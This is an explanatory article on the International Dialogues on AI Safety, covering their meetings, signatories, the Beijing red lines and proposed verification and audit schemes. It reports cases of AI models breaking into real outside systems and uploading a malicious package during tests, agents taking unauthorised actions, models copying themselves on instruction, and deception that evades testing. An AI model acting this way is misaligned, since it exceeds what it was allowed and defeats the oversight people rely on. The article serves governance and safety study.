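# The International Dialogues on AI Safety: Talks Between Western and Chinese Scientists

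## What the dialogues are and who takes part

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance experts from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. These risks include terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Four more meetings have followed, the latest in London in April 2026. Participants sign a consensus statement at or after each meeting, but it does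 not bind any government or company.

### Track-two dialogue

IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, which means that its participants do not represent their governments, but the talks are meant to inform or prepare official ones. Official talks between governments are called track one. Joseph Montville coined both terms in 1981, when he was at the US State Department. A scientist in a track-two meeting can suggest an idea without committing a ministry to it, and can drop it later. The same is true at an academic conference, but participants in a track-two dialogue also want what they work out to reach officials.

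In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. The same month, DefenseScoop (2024) reported, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met unofficially in Thailand, in a series separate from IDAIS. Official talks are still new. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, reported the start of a US–China dialogue on AI only in September 2026, the month of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

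At least one other unofficial series has also produced an agreed text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) resulted from four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing, the eighth round of a dialogue among former officials, academics and people from industry. IDAIS differs mainly in who takes part, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) accordingly classifies it as a track-two dialogue that brings scientists together.

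IDAIS participants meet and work out the text of a consensus statement together, whereas an open letter is written first and then circulated for signatures. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same people sign both. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a one-sentence open letter. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) covers a more recent one, which Bengio signed together with Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and IDAIS regular, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Four hundred names on an open letter are evidence of how many researchers hold a view, while two dozen names on an IDAIS statement are evidence that people from rival countries could accept the same wording.

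The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is separate from IDAIS. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain mandated the series of reports, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts summarise the scientific evidence, but they do not make policy recommendations (AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Governments neither mandated IDAIS nor nominate its members, and its statements consist largely of recommendations.

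### The Pugwash model

People around the dialogues often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs as a precedent. At those conferences, scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's account of the third IDAIS meeting, opens with Pugwash. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted that meeting. The signatories of the second statement referred to the same history when they credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert thermonuclear catastrophe.

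*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) traces the conferences to July 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto by eleven eminent scientists, including Albert Einstein. It urged their colleagues to "assemble in conference" about the danger of nuclear war. Two years later the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The leaders invited people by personal recommendation, relied on science as a common language across the blocs, and hoped to pass their findings discreetly to governments through political contacts. The Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

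Much of this is also true of IDAIS, which is small and private and relies on the reputations of famous scientists. The numbers at the start also match, as four of the 19 people who signed the first IDAIS statement worked in China.

The likeness also fails in other ways, most importantly in how much contact already exists. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to talk about security. Today American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China has been the United States' largest research partner since 2017. IDAIS is therefore hardly creating contact where there was none. If it adds something, it is by getting very senior people to commit to shared positions and present them to officials.

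IDAIS also differs from Pugwash in publishing its statements, in English and Chinese, with names and a press release, whereas the Pugwash scientists meant to relay ideas quietly. Because governments owned the bombs, physicists could reach the owners by persuading governments, but private companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Gardels concedes that national security worries and the companies' money now set the pace of development. Pugwash also grew into an institution with working groups and, by 1971, thirty national groups, while IDAIS is still a series of short meetings supported by one small organisation.

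The nuclear arms control discussions between American and Chinese scientists are less famous but may be a closer precedent. The historian Zuoyue Wang has studied them and asks what role American-educated Chinese scientists played. Yao and Zhang both earned their doctorates in the United States.

### The five meetings and their organisers

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
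| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Shared understanding of extreme risks; joint action on them |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines |
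| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems; loss of control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Some published dates and places conflict. The series' website dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is when the participants released their statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dated the same day, places the meeting "earlier this month" at Ditchley Park. Gardels wrongly places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit at the start of November. For Venice, FAR.AI gives 6–8 September, one day fewer than the website. The details for London come from a Chinese-language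 notice, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

A small staff organises the dialogues, and the four conveners give the series its standing. The partners for the first meeting were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley; FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy; and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private policy conversations. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed that meeting with FAR.AI and later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the non-profit that has organised the dialogues since. Heide studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, and McGurk led a team of engineers at Meta, according to FAR.AI's profiles *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*.

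The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI announced that the separation was complete in May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. The two remain close, since FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF runs the dialogues, does research on AI governance, and advises other non-profits.

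SAIF states that it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The grants on public record come from American foundations. Good Ventures lists two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended them for SAIF's "work on AI policy", which is broader than the dialogues. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for IDAIS. These records do not cover any contributions from the local co-hosts, in money or in kind.

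### How a meeting runs: Beijing, March 2024

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) describes the two-day Beijing meeting. On the first day, scientists presented their research agendas in AI safety, and the group discussed possible systems of regulation. By the end of the day, they had a consensus statement recommending a set of red lines, meaning things that an AI system must never do, or never be able to do, whatever the benefit.

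On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The scientists presented the red lines and discussed existential risk and the need for international cooperation. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic, though it was SAIF's parent organisation at the time.

This second day is what makes the event track two in the full sense. The officials and executives received a finished text and, at least formally, had no hand in its wording. One day is very little time for two dozen people to agree on a page of policy, so somebody probably brought a draft. FAR.AI's description leaves out who wrote it and how the group settled disagreements, so an outsider cannot tell which demands the participants gave up to reach consensus.

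Later meetings followed the same pattern but allowed more time for it. FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that participants in Venice spent the first half of the programme on the statement, and that policy experts and former heads of state joined for the second half. In Shanghai the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

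### Who signs

The website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety lists the signatories of the first four statements and their positions. The table groups them by main position, except for the last column, which overlaps with the others.

| Statement | Total | Scientists at universities and institutes | Law, policy and civil society | Officials, past or serving | Company staff | SAIF and FAR.AI | Working in China |
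|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Venice | 31 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

The categories overlap. Tang Jie, for instance, is both a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and counts here as company staff. Even so, the number of academic scientists has barely changed while the lists have grown by two thirds. The growth came from policy people, officials, companies and the organisers, who supplied about one in six of the Venice signatures. The length of a list therefore overstates its scientific support. Only six people signed all four texts: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)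 names the four conveners among the signatories.

The best-known former officials are Fu Ying, once China's vice foreign minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who signed in Venice. A few signatories were still in public service. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and two signatories of the Shanghai statement worked at a research academy under China's industry ministry. The dialogues are still unofficial, because a signature commits only the person who gives it, but foreign ministries presumably view the signatures of current and former officials differently from a professor's.

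Most of the companies that would have to carry out the recommendations are not represented among the signatories, and Chinese developers are better represented than Western ones. The Chinese signatories include the chief executive of Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun and the head of RealAI, a smaller firm. The only employee of a leading Western developer is Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who is also a professor at New York University and signed in Venice and Shanghai. Elon Musk's xAI is represented only by an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Nobody on the four lists gives a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent.

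The people who signed a statement were also not always the people who attended the meeting. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement, but the organisers do not name him among the prominent people present. They were unlikely to leave out a Turing Award winner who had convened the series, so he most likely signed remotely. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not among the 32 signatories. Robinson joined the Venice meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented their statement to the policymakers, so she probably signed a text that others had drafted. Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the Venice meeting and posed for the photograph there, but he is missing from its list of signatories, which may be a mistake on the website.

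## Red lines: what AI systems must never do

Participants in the dialogues have written about red lines since the first meeting, but they have not always used the term in the same way. At Ditchley Park in 2023, they agreed on what should happen once an AI system crosses a red line, without naming any. In Beijing in 2024, they named five. In Shanghai in 2025, they asked for global red lines on how AI systems behave, with outsiders able to verify that developers respect them.

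### From Ditchley Park to Shanghai

Under the Ditchley statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in English and Chinese, whoever runs an AI system that crosses a red line must immediately shut it down along with all its copies, and governments should cooperate to keep this possible. Developers of the most advanced models should also show regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross a red line. The Chinese text is stricter because developers do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence.

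Shutting down every copy of a model is the hardest part. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy and no government can recall them all. The signatories wanted owners to register open-source copies and derivatives above a certain level of capability, but criminals are unlikely to register theirs.

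Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied the missing list under five headings: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues. They did not repeat the shutdown rule and instead focused on prevention, placing the burden of proof on developers. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued at the next meeting, developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

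In Hong Kong in January 2025, Russell explained why one might list prohibitions instead of simply requiring AI systems to be safe, as reported by Gu (2025) in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*. A general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that "safe" is hard to define, but people can "write down some things that you definitely don't want the systems to do". A system that respected every red line could still be unsafe in some way that nobody had listed.

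The Shanghai statement of July 2025 took up Russell's emphasis on behaviour. IDAIS's summary describes "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The signatories also said that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. In its *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI identified this claim as the main change, because earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future. Concordia AI is not neutral, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

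In the Chinese press, Gu (2025) drew a different contrast in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, writing that the Beijing statement had mainly urged industry restraint to prevent misuse, while the Shanghai statement was about aligning and controlling general-purpose systems. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, because four of the five Beijing lines concern what a system might do even if nobody misuses it.

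### The wording of the Beijing lines

The five lines look alike on the page, but they forbid different kinds of thing.

| Line | What the wording forbids | Terms without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An ability: to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | "assistance", "similar or greater abilities" |
| Power seeking | An action: increasing its own power and influence "unduly" | "unduly", "influence" |
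| Assisting weapon development | An effect on people: making them "substantially" more able to design weapons of mass destruction | "substantially", "actors" |
| Cyberattacks | An ability: to carry out attacks "autonomously" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | An ability: to "consistently" mislead designers or regulators about the other four lines | "consistently" |

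The replication line also covers a system that creates new systems as capable as itself or more so. The phrase "approval and assistance" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system must need both, so that a model which copies itself on command but without help crosses the line, or that only a system able to act with neither does. The signatories may not have noticed the ambiguity, but whether a real case discussed below crosses the line depends on which reading is used.

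The word "unduly" in the red line on power-seeking implies that some gains in power are acceptable. An AI agent that opens a cloud computing account to finish a job has gained a little power, and its user may be happy with that. Whether the gain is undue depends on what someone authorised, but the statement does not explain what counts as authorisation. It is also unclear whether a system crosses the line only if it aims to gain power, or also if it gains power without aiming to.

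Whether a model crosses the red line on weapons depends on whom it helps and what other resources they have. A model might help a chemistry student a great deal and a state laboratory not at all, and it might help the student less if they already have a search engine and a good library. The signatories did not specify which users or what existing resources to assume. They also said that no AI system should violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Those treaties bind states, so a computer program cannot violate them in the legal sense. Presumably the signatories meant that a system must not help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

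The red line on cyberattacks is defined partly by the harm they cause. A tester can watch a model break into a dummy network, but no one loses money there, so someone has to judge whether the same skills would cause serious losses on a real one. The statement gives no figure for "serious", and a loss that a large bank could easily absorb could close a small hospital.

Deception is the strangest of the five red lines because a system that crossed it successfully would appear not to have crossed it. If a system could consistently mislead its designers and regulators about what it can do, they would conclude that it was within the lines. Tests can therefore expose only systems that deceive badly or occasionally. This also limits what we can conclude from the Shanghai signatories' claim about present systems. Researchers know of those cases because they noticed them, so the systems did not fool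 everyone on those occasions.

### Ability and behaviour

Suppose a model can plan and carry out a damaging cyberattack but refuses every request to do so and never attacks on its own initiative. A ban on ability would forbid this model, while a ban on behaviour would allow it.

There are good reasons for the stricter rule. Refusals are only as reliable as the training behind them, and the Ditchley signatories warned that users could easily bypass the safety filters of the time. Anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Testers can also look for an ability before release, before it has harmed anyone. Waiting for the forbidden behaviour would defeat the purpose of the line when the result could be a weapon that kills millions or a system that people can no longer switch off.

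The stricter rule has a serious drawback, however, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in software is also useful to the people who repair them, and a ban on the ability would take the tool away from them as well as from attackers. Developers also can never quite prove that they have met a demand worded "No AI system should be able to." One successful attack proves that a model has the ability, whereas a hundred failures may only show that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions.

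A ban on behaviour leaves useful abilities alone. Russell's explanation suggests that it appeals to scientists because people can more easily agree on what a machine must not do than on everything it must be incapable of doing. But someone has to observe the behaviour. Testers can do this in realistic simulations, though a model may act differently in the world. They can estimate a system's propensity, which is how likely it is to act in a certain way when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Such an estimate can come before any harm, so the ban relies less on accidents to reveal the behaviour. However, propensity is harder to measure than ability because testers have to anticipate the opportunities.

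IDAIS has sometimes blurred the difference between what a system can do and what it does. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the release about the Beijing meeting, summarises the lines as a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate or improve themselves, seek power or deceive. The statement's line on power only forbids a system from taking actions to gain power unduly. The summary would rule out any system capable of seeking power, which arguably includes every competent agent with internet access.

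Outside the dialogues, governments mostly regulate what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 on capabilities. The study finds this focus on uses a poor match for the international debate on red lines, including the later Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is built around capabilities. A law against a use can punish a defendant with a fine or prison, but it does little against a system that acts without instructions, the case that worries the IDAIS signatories most.

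Red lines can cover both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies them to both and cites the Beijing statement as a similar idea. Zeng, Guan and colleagues also want red lines to constrain both advanced AI and the "related AI actors". Zeng Yi signed the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements. However, only one of the five Beijing red lines, the one on weapons, refers to what people might do with a system's help.

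### Three test cases

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

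The World Economic Forum gives breaking into computer systems as an example of what a red line should forbid, and the models clearly did that. The Beijing line on cyberattacks is harder to apply. Malicious code in a public repository can reach everyone who installs it, so a model that can put it there unaided can very probably cause serious losses. If the line forbids the ability, as its wording suggests, these models very likely crossed it. If the line is crossed only when losses occur, someone has to estimate the damage and decide whether it is serious. People had told the models to attack a simulation, and nobody had approved the real targets. This weakens the possible objection that the models were not acting "autonomously" because people had set them the task of attacking.

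We can learn little from the incidents about the other lines. The models gained access to machines that nobody had authorised them to use, which is an undue increase in power if that phrase is read broadly. But by Anthropic's account they were trying to finish an assignment, so they did not cross that line either if power seeking requires power to be the aim.

In a similar but better controlled case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber evaluations, with no known harm (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). All 19 would have violated a red line against unauthorised actions, but none would have violated one that requires serious harm, though the abilities behind them might have.

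The best evidence on the self-improvement line is Anthropic's estimate, also from September 2026, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact number deserves some caution. On this evidence Claude did not cross the line, because people supervised its work and led the rest, so both human approval and assistance were present.

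The estimate does show how the line could gradually fail without anyone noticing when. The statement sets no minimum for human assistance. If Claude led 95% of the work and a manager signed off on each new model, the approval would still be explicit, and some human assistance would remain. Who controls the training matters more. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference that July, according to Concordia AI, that once AI is in charge of its own training it will develop faster and could exceed human forecasts and control. A better line might therefore name the decisions that people must keep, such as when to start a training run and whether to release the result.

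The third case concerns replication. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two models with downloadable weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let each run commands on a computer. They then instructed each model to copy itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

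Whether the models crossed the line depends on how one reads "approval and assistance". The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but the models then did the work without further help. If the line requires that a system need both approval and assistance to copy itself, the study's title is right. If a system crosses the line only when it needs neither, the trials are not quite enough evidence, because no model copied itself unasked. But a model's ability to carry out the steps hardly depends on who gives the order. One could also count the software and computer access that the researchers provided as assistance, although any company that deploys an AI agent provides much the same.

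So the models probably did cross the line as the signatories wrote it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they copied files already within reach and started a program on a machine the researchers controlled. To escape human control, a system would also have to get its weights out of a protected data centre, find computers to run on, and keep people from shutting them down. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement, which shifted the focus from ability to behaviour. There is no record of whether his results influenced that change, but they show why the Beijing wording had become hard to use.

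### An attempt to make the lines measurable

The Beijing signatories had asked for ways to put the red lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one of the fullest attempts, a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It came out in the same week as the Shanghai meeting, which the laboratory co-hosted. The framework grew out of a proposal by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who had suggested a year earlier that developers set yellow lines as warnings ahead of the red ones.

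According to Concordia AI, the framework covers seven areas: cyberoffence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Four of the Beijing headings are recognisable here, with replication and improvement now separate. The framework omits nuclear weapons. It also has no separate category for power seeking, perhaps because the drafters could not find a test for when a system "unduly" increases its power.

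The two lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is fit for routine deployment with monitoring. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing the red line requires suspending development or deployment. That is milder than the Ditchley rule, which would also have required shutting down every existing copy.

The accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested 18 leading models. None crossed a red line in the areas tested, and none reached the yellow line in cyberoffence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, with some reasoning models in yellow. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's opinions. The researchers could not rule out that most models also belonged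 in yellow for biological and chemical risks, and they called for more detailed study.

The result for self-replication is hard to reconcile with the Fudan study, which had reported seven months earlier that models had crossed a red line. The results differ because the two teams drew the line in different places, not because the models had become less capable. For Pan and colleagues, one working copy was enough, while the framework reserves red for a more dangerous level of ability. I think the framework's choice is more sensible, but it shows how much power lies with whoever turns a written red line into a test. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models, so it was partly setting the limits for its own products.

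The cyberoffence result is now out of date. About a year after 18 models had all stayed below the warning line, newer models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests. This is probably partly because abilities grew very quickly and partly because the earlier tests were too easy. Such a threshold is useful only if somebody repeats the tests on every new generation of models and makes them harder as the models improve.

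### Were the lines realistic?

The list drew doubts from the start. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* called it a "wish list" and asked whether it was realistic. The test cases strengthen this objection. Taken together and literally, the Ditchley rule and the Beijing wording would have required the shutdown of two popular models and all their copies after the Fudan results. This would have been impossible because the weights were already on countless private machines. People will not take a red line seriously for long if it requires an impossible penalty for something that ordinary models can do.

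The best reply is that the signatories described the list as a basis for coordination, not a finished rule. They asked for tests that would make it precise and conceded that enforcement would take "a concerted effort". On this view, the Fudan study showed that one sentence was too broad, and the framework made the kind of correction the signatories had wanted. An early crossing may even be a reason to enforce the red lines sooner, since it shows that abilities once thought distant are not.

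That reply works for replication, where a narrower line can still mark a real danger, but less well if developers move the line whenever a model reaches it. The signatories promised to build on their list, but did not say who may relax it or on what evidence. A threshold set before the test results are known would be more credible, particularly if the developer does not set it alone.

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) makes a more basic objection to lists. It argues that prohibitions drawn up case by case are always reactive, because people add each rule only after a new danger has occurred. The paper proposes looking for danger in the patterns of reasoning that produce harmful outputs. It mainly criticizes narrow rules, such as a ban on instructions for making a particular drug. The Beijing lines are much more general, but they are still open to the same objection. They don't mention,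 for example, a model that attacks a real company because it believes, or prefers to believe, that the company is part of a test.

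## How developers and states would show that AI is safe

In Venice in September 2024, the signatories moved from listing red lines to asking how anyone would know whether developers respect them. Their proposals combine assurance, verification and enforcement, which are easier to judge separately. Assurance means that a developer persuades its own country's regulator that a model is safe. Verification means that an outsider, perhaps a rival state, can check the claim. Enforcement means that whoever breaks the rules faces penalties. A country can have one without the others. For example, a developer may satisfy its regulator with confidential test results that foreign governments cannot see, and an inspector may discover a breach that nobody has the power to punish.

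### One model through the Venice scheme

Under the statement that IDAIS issued after its Venice meeting, developers of large or highly capable models would have to register them with their governments and disclose information about them. The signatories did not specify how large or capable a model must be for this duty to apply, what developers must disclose, or whether they must register before training begins. The earlier Beijing statement covered large training runs as well as finished models, but it also gave no numerical threshold.

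The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold is fixed, while the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, 20 months after a threshold was set at the frontier, new frontier models would be trained with ten times as much computing power. Regulators also rely on companies to report how much computing power they used and have no independent way to check.

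The regulator would next compare the model with an early-warning threshold, a level of capability showing that a model may be near a red line. Limited testing is enough for a model below the threshold, but the company has to do much more for one above it, so where the threshold is set matters a great deal. The signatories did not specify a capability, a test or who would decide. For this model, the threshold could be as low as finding one unknown flaw in a popular program, which many harmless models might manage, or as high as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, which might come too late to serve as a warning.

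If the model exceeds the threshold, the company must submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to train further or release. The signatories wanted the argument to be quantitative and strong enough to "convince the scientific community". They didn't say what probability of catastrophe would be low enough, or how a regulator would know that the scientific community was convinced.

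For cyberattacks, the company could at least estimate how often its safeguards fail. It is hard to see how it could do the same for deception, since a model that deceives well also passes its tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that test results put no upper limit on this risk. They want auditors to look inside models as well, and cite an experiment in which simple detectors reading a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they judge that such methods are not yet mature enough to supply the evidence that tests cannot. A developer today probably could not write the safety case the signatories had in mind, at least for hidden objectives.

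Independent auditors would then examine the model before release, with enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to check its claims. The signatories wrote that states "should" mandate these audits, but only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case for a model above the threshold before further training or deployment. This outside veto, the strongest check in the scheme, is therefore optional. The statement also leaves open who would accredit and pay the auditors, and what would happen if the experts disagreed.

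After release, the company would monitor the model's behaviour automatically and report its use in critical systems. Run-time checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions that the safety case did not cover. Like the Ditchley shutdown rule, this is feasible only while the company keeps the weights private.

If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, the company should report the incident, and the authorities should already have a contingency plan. The signatories set no deadline or severity threshold for reporting, and they did not name anyone who could order a shutdown across several countries. Governments have begun to fill a small part of this gap. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

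An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that states adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs that trigger an agreed response). It could later set standards for verification. The statement does not cover the body's membership, voting rules or budget.

### Market access as the penalty

The scheme's main penalty, loss of access to global markets, dates from Beijing. The signatories there wanted access to depend on whether an international audit found that a country's regulations met global standards. In Venice they kept market access as one example of a possible incentive or penalty. The Beijing condition applies to a country's laws and not to individual models, so a careful company would lose its foreign customers if its country regulated AI badly. A careless company in a well-regulated country would keep its foreign customers until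 the regulator discovered the problem.

The penalty would also be weakest against the states that matter most. China and the United States have large home markets, and a government that builds AI for its own military does not need export customers. American controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so there is less trade left to withhold. The Chinese government may also see a market barrier in the name of safety as ordinary protectionism. Dong complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" already also serve as tools of industrial policy that shield American firms. A neutral international audit might address that complaint, but the signatories did not describe how to choose the auditors.

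### Three routes to verification

The Venice signatories expected comprehensive verification to combine independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips.

| Route | What a rival state might learn | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Internal documents, weaknesses in security, and the weights if auditors have full access | Models and training runs that the company conceals | Short audits work; audits that can rule out deliberate deception do not |
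| Software records | What the company ran and when, and perhaps how it trains its models | False entries, and work on machines that keep no records | Ordinary logs exist; records that a rival could trust are mostly designs |
| Mechanisms on chips | Where the chips are and how heavily the owner uses them | Older chips, hidden data centres, small clusters | Basic counters exist; tamper-resistant ones need years of work |

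*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues including Bengio, sorts audits into four levels. The most basic takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000–600,000. Auditors query the model and read a few internal documents, but take the company's word for most things. At the next level, they spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading its records and interviewing staff, which costs about $1 million or more. The Venice audit is roughly at this level. It would catch negligence but could still miss secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

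That may be good enough for a domestic regulator. A rival state would want the top level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" and consider infeasible today. It would need several independent teams, surprise inspections, and hardware that can prove how it has been used. They thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Software records are easy for a company to keep but also easy to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all of a computing cluster's traffic with taps on its network, so that inspectors need not rely on the operator's logs. The design is still only schematic. A tap that records all the traffic may also capture model weights and customers' data, so states would worry about who controls the recordings.

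Chips are further behind. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters of arithmetic operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but these are meant for debugging, and a cheating operator could probably interfere with them.

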